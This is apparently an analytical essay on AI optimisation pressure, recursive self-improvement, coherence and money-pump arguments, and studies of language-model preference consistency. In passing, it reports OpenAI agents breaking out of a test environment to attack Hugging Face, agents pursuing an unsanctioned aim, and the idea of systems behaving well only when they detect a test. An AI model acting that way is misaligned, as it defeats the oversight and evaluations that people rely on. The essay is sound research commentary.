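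In Claude's supervised work, Anthropic's staff decide what the next model should be good at, and Claude carries out tasks towards that end. The improvements go into a successor and the model doing the work stays as it was, so Claude is part of the outside pressure on the next model, along with the engineers and gradient descent, rather than an agent optimising itself. The 26 per cent is therefore better evidence for the already-optimised claim than for the self-optimisation claim. It suggests that future models will have undergone even more design work than today's, and that AI will have done much of it.

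Fully automating AI research would not change this by itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor fully autonomously.) An AI could reach that stage while pursuing only the company's aims. It would be self-optimising in Yudkowsky's sense only if it improved itself, or built other agents, because doing so served its own goals. Outsiders might not see the difference until the company told the AI to stop.

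### Narrow pressure and bans on self-improvement

Someone can accept that training applies enormous pressure but deny that the pressure is general. DeepMind's game-playing systems are the standard examples. As Ord recounts, reinforcement learning quickly made them far better than people at Go and Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. A system that was superhuman at Go could not play noughts and crosses.

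Language models combine this kind of training with the breadth of pretraining. In 2025 Ord hypothesised that as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, models would improve greatly on the tasks they trained on and gain less elsewhere. METR later found that models do much worse on tasks no program can check. This fits the hypothesis, because reinforcement learning is easier when a program can check the results, but it isn't decisive, because those tasks may also be harder in themselves. Developers can keep adding tasks until the training covers most kinds of work, though this would still leave out any skill that nobody knows how to score.

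A reader of Yudkowsky and alexei suggested that a "limited genie", an AI that carries out orders and has restricted abilities, might be powerful enough to matter without having undergone strong, general optimisation pressure. For example, an AI that designs viruses could threaten humanity's survival with no ability outside biology. The claim that powerful agents will already be highly optimised is more plausible for agents that need many different skills to have their effect.

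Designers might also forbid self-improvement. Retraining a large model takes a great deal of computing power, which a company can ration and monitor. The outside tools that KANSI's supervisors would have to catch are harder to ban, because building them looks like ordinary work. Yudkowsky notes that his comparison with a uranium pile is imperfect, because the pile doesn't resist the neutron-absorbing rod that slows its reaction, while an agent with a reason to improve itself might look for a way round an obstacle to doing so.

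Anthropic's figures indicate the scale at which a ban would have to work. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. This shows that a company can screen actions in bulk, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed. Enforcing a ban would also be harder than the monitor's current task, because Anthropic wants its agents to work on AI, and a ban would mean giving up much of the speed METR measured.

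### What would count against each claim

An agent that could affect humanity's survival after little training, or after training on a narrow range of tasks, would be strong evidence against the already-optimised claim. The clearest case would be a short, well-understood program that became this powerful just by running on more computers. Models that kept getting more powerful while their gains stayed within the tasks they had trained on would also count against the claim. Either test requires people to say beforehand which kinds of optimisation pressure they are counting.

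If AI did a growing share of research while progress slowed to its old pace, k would look low, which would be evidence against the self-optimisation claim. The slowdown would count only if nobody had decided to slow down, and Anthropic expects its own measurements to shift if companies coordinate on pacing their work. Poor returns would also be weaker evidence if the agents had never been free to make large changes.

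Researchers could also test the argument by giving capable agents long tasks in which improving their own tools or training would clearly help, and permission to do it. If the agents understood the opportunity and regularly did not take it, the supposed incentive would look weak. If they improved themselves only when permitted and stopped when told to, the incentive would be real but controllable, which is the outcome KANSI's designers need. Such tests would be most informative on agents near the level of power the claim is about, since weaker agents might behave differently. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme "intelligence explosion" in advance.

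## The argument that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent

Strong, general optimisation pressure matters to AI safety partly because it may make an agent's choices look coherent. Arbital's coherence essay argues that incoherent choices cause losses that people can recognise, and that strong, general optimisation removes losses that are easy to find. It concludes that an agent without those losses will look coherent to us.

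### Incoherence as a visible loss

Arbital's first example is a traveller who prefers being in San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for a taxi ride to satisfy each preference. Starting in Berkeley, the traveller rides to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley, spending $150 to end up where they started. They may then be willing to make the same trip again.

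The traveller is back in Berkeley with $150 less than if they had stayed there. We can call this a loss without deciding which city they like best, as long as they consistently prefer more money to less.

Someone who can be led round such a loop is open to a **money pump**. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets a stricter standard, under which the victim must know in advance what choices are coming and still pay for something they could have kept for free. The simple taxi loop doesn't meet this standard, because a traveller who knows that exactly three rides are on offer can see that going on to San Jose means ending up in Berkeley. They prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, so they stop in San Francisco after one ride. Exploiting someone who plans ahead takes a more elaborate series of offers.

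Arbital's second example is a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain (gamble 1A) to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million (gamble 1B). But most people also prefer a 9 per cent chance of $5 million (gamble 2B) to a 10 per cent chance of $1 million (gamble 2A).

No utility function fits both choices. If u₁ and u₅ are the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice means that u₁ > 0.9u₅. The second means that 0.09u₅ > 0.1u₁, and multiplying by ten gives 0.9u₅ > u₁, which contradicts the first. Experimenters can show that some people are inconsistent even if they ask a different group each question. If 60 per cent of one group choose 1A and 60 per cent of a similar group choose 2B, at least 20 per cent of people would give both answers.

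A player with these contradictory preferences can lose money in a game with a switch. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99. The player wins $1 million on 90 to 99 if the switch is at A, or $5 million on 91 to 99 if it is at B. These are gambles 2A and 2B, and the player prefers 2B, so they pay a penny to move the switch from A to B. The host then rolls the die for the tens digit. If it shows 9, A guarantees $1 million and B offers a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. These are gambles 1A and 1B, and the player prefers 1A, so they pay another penny to move the switch back. If the die shows any other digit, both settings pay nothing.

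The player's winnings are always the same as if they had left the switch alone, but they end up one cent poorer nine times in ten and two cents poorer otherwise, an average loss of 1.1 cents. As with the taxi, planning ahead prevents the loss. A player who foresees moving the switch back will keep the first penny, and so play gamble 2A despite preferring 2B.

### Incomplete preferences

Arbital presents these examples as instances of a family of theorems showing that any agent without consistent probabilities and utilities will behave destructively. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem says this. The best known of those that people cite, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

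1. Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if the alternative prize is the same.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

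The traveller violates transitivity and the Allais player violates independence, but the theorem doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it to the album. But they may still be unable to choose, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, although the person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

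A dealer might try to exploit the gap by getting the owner of the egg and the dollar to swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, so that the owner loses a dollar. Thornley's defence is a rule that the agent never accepts anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The owner has already given up the egg with the dollar, so they must refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't go against their preferences, because they don't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the rule never conflicts with a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can plan backwards from the last one.

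By contrast, Doody assumes in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to money pumps. This is true of an agent that judges each trade on its own, but Thornley's agent avoids them because it remembers what it gave up.

Yudkowsky, replying to Thornley, proposed the same kind of swap to establish completeness. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that loses nothing and yet isn't "viewable as Bayesian", and compared Thornley's case to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that we can represent a rock as indifferent to everything, which makes its preferences complete, and that an agent can be as powerful as we like and still have a gap between two options. Another reader thought that such an agent would be almost the same as a utility maximiser. Thornley agreed for an agent with one gap, but said that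 an agent with many could behave very differently.

Shah offered a small theorem showing that an agent has no cycles in its preferences if nobody can money-pump it. Thornley accepted it but noted that an agent without such cycles may still lack a utility function. They then largely agreed. Shah saw the doubt about completeness as another form of his own objection, since the theorems don't show that an AI must have preferences in the first place.

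Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness works if "preference" just means a disposition to choose. Bales thinks the gap in the argument is continuity, for which nobody has produced a money pump. For example, an AI that counts infinite suffering as infinitely bad would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of it, a 1 per cent risk, or a risk of one in a billion. That is strange, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because each penny buys a real reduction in risk.

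So an agent can avoid every guaranteed loss without having a utility function, and optimisation that only removes losses may not give it one. Such optimisation would stop the traveller from going round in circles, but it need not fill a gap in an agent's preferences that causes no loss.

### What optimisation pressure removes

In Arbital's second step, several pressures can remove incoherence even if nobody is aiming for coherence. Programmers who see their AI spend $150 on a pointless trip will change it. Reinforcement learning that rewards profit will favour agents that keep the money, and natural selection will favour animals that don't waste energy running in circles. The agent itself may also notice the waste and try to stop. Arbital therefore expects the loop to disappear even if we don't know which of these pressures will act. An incoherence that training missed would survive only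 if the agent also missed it when trying to improve itself.

The pressure towards coherence grows when other agents are present. *Agency and Coherence* describes a population of simple replicators with fixed reflexes. Those that never undo their own progress reach favourable situations more reliably, so selection favours them. A coherent rival can also deliberately set up the sequences of events that trap an incoherent replicator, which would occur only by chance in a lifeless environment.

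Bales doubts that this pressure will make advanced AI immune to exploitation. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other benefits.

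Immunity to exploitation is worth having only if someone would otherwise exploit the agent. A person who wants to exploit an AI's circular preferences about a rare mineral has to know about them and have some of the mineral to trade. They might also find it easier to lie to the AI or threaten it, and those tactics would work just as well on a perfect utility maximiser.

Immunity also has drawbacks. Teaching an AI about financial markets might save it more money than the same effort put into making its preferences consistent. Another drawback arises when an AI designs its own successor. An AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might build a successor without this cycle by reversing the last preference. The successor will then pay to replace C with A, which its maker regards as paying to make things worse, because the maker prefers C.

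Bales concludes that optimisation will push advanced AI towards *approximating* a utility maximiser, particularly in situations it often encounters and in those where exploitation is a serious risk. Such an AI might avoid only the kinds of exploitation that people can carry out, which is close to what Arbital predicts.

Wei Dai considers Arbital's argument useful but thinks it was never meant to be airtight, and describes three ways an agent could remain incoherent despite strong optimisation. The first is that the agent meets situations unlike any it was trained for. If its training was broad enough to make it maximise an explicit utility function, it might stay coherent in those situations, but its goals could be very hard to predict.

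AI systems could also remain incoherent because computing is expensive. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, has suggested keeping AI systems safe by optimising them to use little computing. Such a system might keep some inconsistencies because removing them would take more computing than leaving them in. Dai expects computing to become very cheap, so a developer who ignored this restriction would gain a large advantage.

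Finally, the designers may want an incoherent agent. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, suggested handling moral uncertainty by picking a moral theory at random for each decision. Such a system could fund a project under one theory and cancel it under the next. Dai warns that the system, while acting on one theory, might rewrite itself to favour that theory, or might merge several theories if the merger is better by the standards of each.

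*Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) questions whether optimisation tends towards a single fixed utility function, since selection has given humans and other animals values that vary with context. One reader replied that agents will tend to fix the inconsistencies they notice in things they care about, but won't want to become utility maximisers in everything, because that would mean giving up some of their present values. Another reader pointed out that such an agent could leave itself unchanged and still build a separate machine that maximises one thing.

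### What people would be able to predict

Arbital concedes that full coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, because its beliefs would have to respect every logical connection between them, including those it hasn't discovered. Suppose we ask an agent how likely it is that 8,051 has smaller factors. Without time to calculate, it might say 70 per cent. We then ask how likely it is that 8,051 has smaller factors *and* equals 90² − 7². The agent easily checks the second part, recalls that a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), and finds that the number is 83 × 97. It therefore answers 100 per cent, which is higher than the probability it gave for the first part alone.

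Two statements can't be more likely to both be true than either is alone, so the agent's answers violate a law of probability, and it received no new evidence between them. It never held both beliefs at the same time, but someone who wrote down its answers would see the conflict.

Checking for all such conflicts quickly becomes impossible. Only 300 yes-or-no questions have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible combinations of answers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

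Arbital therefore considers two weaker claims. One is that advanced agents will strictly obey some theory of rationality designed for limited computing power. Arbital describes this as plausible, but it leaves a large gap because nobody knows what the theory would be. The other is that people will not be able to predict any specific, large violation, and Arbital rests its practical conclusions on this claim. The agent can find any violation simple enough for a person to foresee, and it will gain by removing any that does enough damage for us to care about.

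Arbital itself lists several loopholes in the argument. We might be able to predict violations of coherence that do the agent no harm, since removing them wouldn't be worth even a little computing. Nobody could use such violations to make the agent waste resources or accept a result it likes less. Thornley's preferential gaps could be among them.

The Arbital essay also assumes that if we can't predict any specific incoherence, we should reason about the agent as though it were coherent. It identifies no relevant case where this fails, but doesn't prove that there is none. The argument might not apply to some unusual mind designs. There may also be something better than probability theory and expected utility, and an agent using it would look incoherent by their standards. People haven't studied the subject long enough to rule this out. A known-algorithm non-self-improving AI (KANSI) might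 also be powerful without being optimised enough for the argument to apply.

Because of these exceptions, Arbital advises against relying on coherence for safety. We shouldn't predict that an advanced agent will make a particular incoherent mistake, but a safe development method should not fail catastrophically if the agent turns out to be incoherent.

### Whether every behaviour counts as coherent

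If any behaviour maximises some utility function, as Shah argues, then saying that an agent appears coherent doesn't rule out any behaviour. If each ride the traveller takes has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, going round the loop gives a total utility of 3. A robot that twitches forever also counts as a perfect utility maximiser.

One reader worried that the twitching robot might still be dangerous, because an agent that wanted to twitch as much as possible would gather resources and protect itself from breaking down. Shah replied that a robot whose motors follow random numbers would do neither. We can describe it as maximising something, but it isn't *trying* to. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether an AI has goals that it would pursue by dangerous means.

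Richard Ngo traces the problem to what the preferences rank. The theorem concerns hypothetical choices made at a single moment, but we observe real choices made over time. If the preferences rank *states*, meaning snapshots of the world, the traveller is incoherent, because San Francisco can't be both better and worse than Berkeley. But ranking states also excludes ordinary goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no snapshot shows whether that has happened.

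If the preferences rank whole *histories* instead, the author's goal is allowed, but so is a preference for going round in circles. Even ranking states doesn't fully solve the problem, because the traveller comes back slightly older and with memories of the trip, and so never returns to exactly the same state. An agent that is indifferent between all states also counts as coherent whatever it does. Ngo would rather ask whether an agent is goal-directed, and accept that the answer will be partly subjective.

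Dai's repair is to group together histories that no real optimisation process would be likely to treat differently, and to let a utility function assign one number to each group. Nobody cares which random sequence of twitches a robot makes, so the sequences all belong to the same group, and no utility function can favour the one that happened. But wasting $150 matters in training and to programmers, so histories with and without the waste belong to different groups. A utility function can still represent the author's goal, because people care whether anyone reads a book.

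Ngo and Shah replied that the argument then depends on facts about what people will build, and that coherence adds little to those facts. Dai's version does at least make a claim that could be false. But it doesn't remove the problem of indifference. We still have to assume that the agent cares about money or something money buys, because an agent that cares about neither can waste $150 without contradicting itself.

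*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but looks at when it is useful to treat an agent as a utility maximiser. If this helps us predict what the agent will do, its behaviour will also seem goal-directed. The utility function that Shah invents for the twitching robot doesn't help us predict its behaviour, because we have to know every twitch before we can write the function down.

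Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence does not rule out any behaviour but argues that it can make some behaviour more likely. The pressure can come from the agent itself, from the process that creates it or from competition with other agents. *Agency*, a summary by AI Impacts, which also published Grace's essay, says that this pressure probably exists "if you have preferences". Shah agrees that the argument works for an agent that cares about fairly simple things, but thinks that starting with such an agent already assumes goal-directedness.

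In a 2026 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that Shah's objection misses how the argument works. Most kinds of reinforcement learning score an agent on what happens later, so training would eliminate a preference for histories full of circular trades. He cited the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small step would have been too incoherent to break out of their test environment.

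The attack is good evidence that training can produce agents that steer towards an outcome over many steps. It is weaker evidence that all of their choices fit one utility function, because people can plan a burglary and still give inconsistent answers to the Allais questions.

Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. One must first show that outcomes matter to the AI, and only then does it follow that a very capable AI will act like a utility maximiser. The commenter agreed that reinforcement learning gives good grounds for the first part, but thought Yudkowsky had assumed it without argument in his earlier writing. To show why the first part is needed, the commenter described a pretend stock market run by teenagers who don't care about the play money and only want prices to display funny numbers. Their trades would leave many obvious opportunities for profit.

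A third participant objected that those teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving most of the trading to players with consistent strategies. This is Grace's pressure from competition, and it works even if none of the teenagers wants to be coherent. But it works by removing players from the market, so it doesn't apply to an AI whose developers keep paying for it even if it wastes money.

### How much optimisation the argument needs

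No fixed number of bits is enough for the coherence argument, because different incoherences cost different amounts to find and fix. For any one of them, the saving has to exceed the cost of the fix:

n × L > c

Here n is how often the situation arises, L is the average loss each time and c is the cost of finding and removing the fault. A $1,000 fix pays for itself after seven taxi loops. In the switch game the agent loses only 1.1 cents a round, so the same fix takes about 91,000 rounds.

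Trial-and-error optimisation also has to detect the loss. Suppose an agent's earnings vary by about $100 from one attempt to the next for unrelated reasons. Averaging over N attempts reduces this variation to 100/√N dollars. A single taxi loop costs more than $100, so it shows up almost immediately. Reducing the variation to 1.1 cents would take (100/0.011)² attempts, or about 83 million, roughly 16 times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made during reinforcement learning. But a programmer who understands the switch game, or an agent that can examine its own choices, could find the fault by thinking through one round.

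The optimisation must also cover the situations in which the fault appears, penalise the resulting loss, and be able to change how the agent chooses in those situations. Pretraining, which rewards prediction, can therefore leave the traveller's preferences unchanged, and so can reinforcement learning that covers only mathematics.

Optimisation of this kind supports Arbital's prediction only if it removes every costly incoherence that observers could have foreseen. The amount of optimisation required therefore depends on the observers. An agent that appears coherent to one person taking notes might not appear coherent to a team that uses other AI systems to search for inconsistencies.

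## Evidence on whether more capable systems behave more coherently

If optimisation removes incoherence, we might expect more capable AI models to behave more coherently than weaker ones. Researchers have tested this mainly by checking either whether a model makes the same mistakes each time it attempts a task or whether its preferences are consistent with one another. Nearly all of these studies compare models by size or benchmark score, so their results are only indirect evidence about optimisation pressure.

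### The hot-mess theory

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, proposed the "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent entities behave *less* coherently. His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 entities, including AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

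None of the raters knew the hypothesis, but the survey measured only their impressions. It also combined several questions, including whether one fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermines itself. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of later work on the theory, pointed out that these two questions can have different answers. A thermostat fits a single goal better than Google does, but a company with many unrelated projects isn't necessarily working against itself.

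### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the theory on the mistakes of AI models. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. **Error-incoherence** is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

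A model's total error can fall while its error-incoherence rises. Suppose a model writes a program that has to pass one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the program passes with probability p, the total error is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p).

| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 40% |
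| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The better model fails a sixth as often and has less variance, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high. With a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. Over many tests, error-incoherence can fall as a model improves if most of the remaining failures are on tests it never passes.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software problems (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of example questions and took three answers with each set.

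Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across all the models and kinds of task. Models also made more errors on the questions that took longer. In the single-test example, more errors mean *lower* error-incoherence, so the way the measure is calculated does not by itself explain the rise.

Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. This doesn't prove that thinking for longer makes answers vary more. Some questions may have one answer that a short argument can support and several that only a long argument can, in which case the longer attempts would vary more whichever model was answering.

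Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more. The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. In the example above, averaging nine attempts by the better model would cut its variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 90 to 50 per cent. An agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

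The results for model size were mixed. The researchers compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. With larger models, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar split. According to the critique, their error-incoherence fell in four of the five question groups and rose only slightly in the hardest.

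Accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions, which may explain part of the rise in error-incoherence, since this measure can go up just because a model gets more answers right. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the raw data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser that moved downhill in small steps on a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The networks trained on 20,000 recorded descents, learning to predict each step. Each network then made its own descents of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, but bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers interpret this as the networks learning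 the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably.

According to the critique, the small networks failed to reach the bottom because they lacked ability, not because they had a different aim. This is fair, because the training data contained only one aim. The experiment shows which kind of error shrinks faster with size, but it can't show whether a large model would pursue the wrong goal consistently.

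### What error-incoherence leaves out

Error-incoherence cannot detect contradictory preferences because it only compares repeated attempts at one task. The traveller who pays $150 to go from Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose and back would score 0 for making the same trip every time. To find the traveller's mistake, we have to compare choices between different pairs of cities. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences could also score close to 1 if it were clumsy.

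Some variation is also deliberate. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time, so a test that treats variation between games as noise would rate a player who follows this strategy as incoherent. Because error-incoherence is a ratio, it can be very high even for a model that rarely makes mistakes.

In reply to the critique, one of the researchers said that calling the measure "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" and reports that its relationship with model size depends on the experiment.

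A commenter defended the measure as evidence about misaligned goals. A capable system that had learned the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, like a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, so scattered errors would be evidence against such a goal. This reasoning works only if the test would lead the system to act on its goal. A system that behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test would make only ordinary mistakes in the test, and these could be as scattered as any other system's.

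The framework also needs a known right answer, so it provides little evidence about open-ended aims. METR's August 2026 investigation describes OpenAI agents that worked together in sustained pursuit of an unsanctioned aim, a kind of behaviour such tests can miss. Hägele and colleagues tested models that were at the frontier in the summer of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

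### Whether preferences form a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences directly. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and fitted a utility function to the answers. The function gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability

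P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both values of σ² are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

This fit improved as models became more capable. Cycles like the traveller's became rarer, making up less than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle. The models' valuations of gambles also came closer to the expected utility of the prizes.

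These results are the closest to a direct test of the taxi loop, and they support the view that coherence grows with capability. But the models only stated their preferences, and they lost nothing by contradicting themselves. When they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

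Another finding from the study is evidence against growing coherence. Larger models' choices between money now and money later fitted a *hyperbolic* curve more closely, in which a delay of t months divides a reward's value by 1 + kt. With k at 0.1, $100 in 12 months is worth about $45 today and $120 in 15 months is worth $48, so the agent prefers to wait for the $120. A year later, the $100 is available immediately and the $120 is worth about $92, so an agent that applies the same curve again will switch to the $100, and someone could charge it a fee for each such switch.

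*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives reason to doubt that models have a stable curve at all. Qwen3 models gave inconsistent answers when questioned more closely than in a standard questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues had excluded models without a consistent curve from their main analysis.

### Forced choices, wording and context

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, different phrasings and different labels, and after long passages of code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these variations. When models were nearly indifferent between two options, they often chose whichever had a particular letter. The researchers treat this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders of the options turns these choices into a 50–50 preference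 and improves the fit.

Forcing a choice can also make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. The study had calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries but allowed a neutral answer, and GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally. The hierarchy returned when the researchers removed the neutral answer. A slight leaning may therefore decide forced choices but be too weak to affect what a model does when it can decline to choose.

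Changing the task matters more than rephrasing the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, which answered either plainly or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one.

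In a separate test on rankings of countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B the least. Differences were significant in 33 of 60 comparisons for Sonnet and 15 of 60 for Llama. With only five models, this is weak evidence that more capable models are less stable. A model that writes better may also adapt more to what readers of a news article or a Reddit post expect, without any change in its preferences. Either way, trade-offs measured in one setting may not apply in another.

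Other studies differ on how much wording matters. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that the prompt can make individual preferences appear or disappear when models choose between names, cities or numbers. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, tested nine open-weight models on flights, restaurants and consumer products, and found that the choice of model affected the results more than the wording did. Wording may have more influence on choices between names or numbers because a model has little reason to prefer one to another.

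### Harder tests of consistency

A utility function can fit a fixed set of choices and still fail on closely related ones. Someone who prefers a quiet flat to a large one should usually prefer an even quieter flat to the large one. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied this idea to outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between every version and 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

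On average, models passed 59.5 per cent of the comparisons, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, passed 80.1 per cent. Larger models did not do consistently better:

| Model | Passed with reasoning off | Passed with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning raised the scores of all three models but lowered that of another, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. The models ranked the versions correctly about 97 per cent of the time when they compared them directly.

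The test is strict because the researchers asked for each choice 20 times, and a single changed answer could make a model fail. The low scores are therefore better evidence against a precise utility function than against a rough ranking, and the choices did follow the expected direction overall. The test is also lenient, because a model that ignored the differences between versions would pass, as its choices would never get worse. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little from one version to the next.

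Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made models do the tasks they chose. Twenty models picked between questions to answer, professional tasks to start, or shorter and longer versions of the same job. More capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles, as in *Utility Engineering*. They were also more inclined to choose the short version when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. This is stronger evidence than stated preferences because each choice determined what the model had to do next. But a consistent ranking of tasks doesn't show that a model would rank them the same way in a different setting, or that it is pursuing any goal beyond the task.

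Graham and colleagues tried to rule out ambiguity and indifference as causes of inconsistent answers. They asked 175 short, clear questions 20 times each, mostly about high-stakes matters or ones with an obvious good answer, and had another model sort the replies into incompatible positions. If a fraction pₖ of the replies take position k, the effective number of positions is e^H, where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. An even split between two positions gives 2. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06. The researchers designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is coherent.

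Versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on one narrow kind of data were much less consistent. One trained to write insecure code described itself in five incompatible ways when the researchers asked who it was. Two models trained on politically slanted economics answers returned to normal consistency when the researchers mixed ordinary data into their training. These results fit the idea that optimisation has to be general to produce coherence. However, the researchers ran only a few such trials. The two least consistent models also lost 20 and 16 points on a school mathematics test, so part of the inconsistency may come from wider damage to their abilities.

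## The argument that strong optimisation of a flawed objective does harm

An agent can choose consistently and still pursue the wrong goal. Designers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they give it a **proxy objective**, a measurable stand-in for their real aim. A common argument about powerful AI is that a proxy that is good enough for a weak optimiser can be disastrous for a strong one.

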